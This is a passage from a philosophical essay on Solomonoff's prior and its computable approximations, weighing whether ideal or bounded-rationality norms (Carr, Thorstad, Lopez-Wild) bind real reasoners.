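No computable predictor can keep η finite over an endless sequence, because its total error would then be finite on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. For any fixed length, some computable predictor is as close to the mixture as we like, but no single algorithm can find, for every length, a predictor within one bit of the mixture. If one could, a weighted average of its outputs would be a computable predictor whose total error on each computable sequence grew only like log n. But Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which that predictor's total error grows in proportion to n.

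Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks avoid this problem because their target is computable. With enough computation, one could measure how far a network is from a target that stops every program after 1,000 steps. That measurement wouldn't show how far the target is from Solomonoff's prior.

### Should norms fit an agent's limits?

Philosophers disagree about whether ideals that nobody can meet have any authority over real reasoners. Jennifer Carr defends such ideals in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022). According to Lopez-Wild, Carr argues that a theory for limited agents has to specify which limits excuse a mistake. Most people would excuse someone who can't memorise a million data points, but not someone whose beliefs come from delusions or implicit bias. Carr argues that only convention separates these cases, and an ideal for unlimited reasoners doesn't need to separate them.

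Lopez-Wild objects that such an ideal makes everyone irrational, whether they plan carefully or rely on horoscopes. Carr could answer that the careful planner comes closer to the ideal, but this requires a measure of closeness. The choice of measure matters. In Li and Teng's example, a predictor within 0.01 bits of the ideal on average can be reduced to guessing for thousands of steps on one source. Sterkenburg similarly criticizes treating Solomonoff's prior as a "gold standard", because researchers can't learn from the advice to approximate it which approximations are better in the short term. He recommends that they examine the assumptions built into their own methods.

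David Thorstad defends norms for limited agents in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* (2024). He thinks an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the capacities that stay fixed over time, gives a principled way to decide which limits matter. The size of working memory counts, but the beliefs it currently holds do not. Agents then have no duties they are unable to fulfil. Thorstad accepts that what is rational will vary between agents. A harder problem is that some biases may also be fixed features of the architecture. His test would then excuse them too, which is hard to accept in the cases Carr describes.

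Lopez-Wild instead uses computability as the test. Under this test, a norm applies to a real agent only if some algorithm could satisfy it, regardless of speed, memory or noise. The test is the same for a person, a computer and a dog, so nobody has to choose which limits count.

But the argument depends on the principle that agents ought to do only what they can do, and many computable procedures are too slow for anyone to carry out. Hart's linear program for a calibrated forecaster has to handle about 10¹³⁰⁰ histories, and the logical induction algorithm is also enormously slow. In practice, these are no more usable than a procedure that converges at an unknown rate. Lopez-Wild could consistently reply that computability is only a minimum requirement, but a theory of what real agents should do would then need further limits, and we would again have to choose among them.

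Computability is a doubtful test of what one agent can do, even as a minimum requirement. An agent with a finite life faces only finitely many questions, and for any finite list of questions some program prints all the right answers. But the agent has no general way to find this program or recognise its answers as correct. An error bound would help, but only if it becomes small enough in time. For Filan and colleagues' prior, the error after t steps is at most 1/t. The average probability of a 100-bit string is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so for a typical string the bound is larger than the probability itself until the algorithm has run for about 10³⁰ steps.
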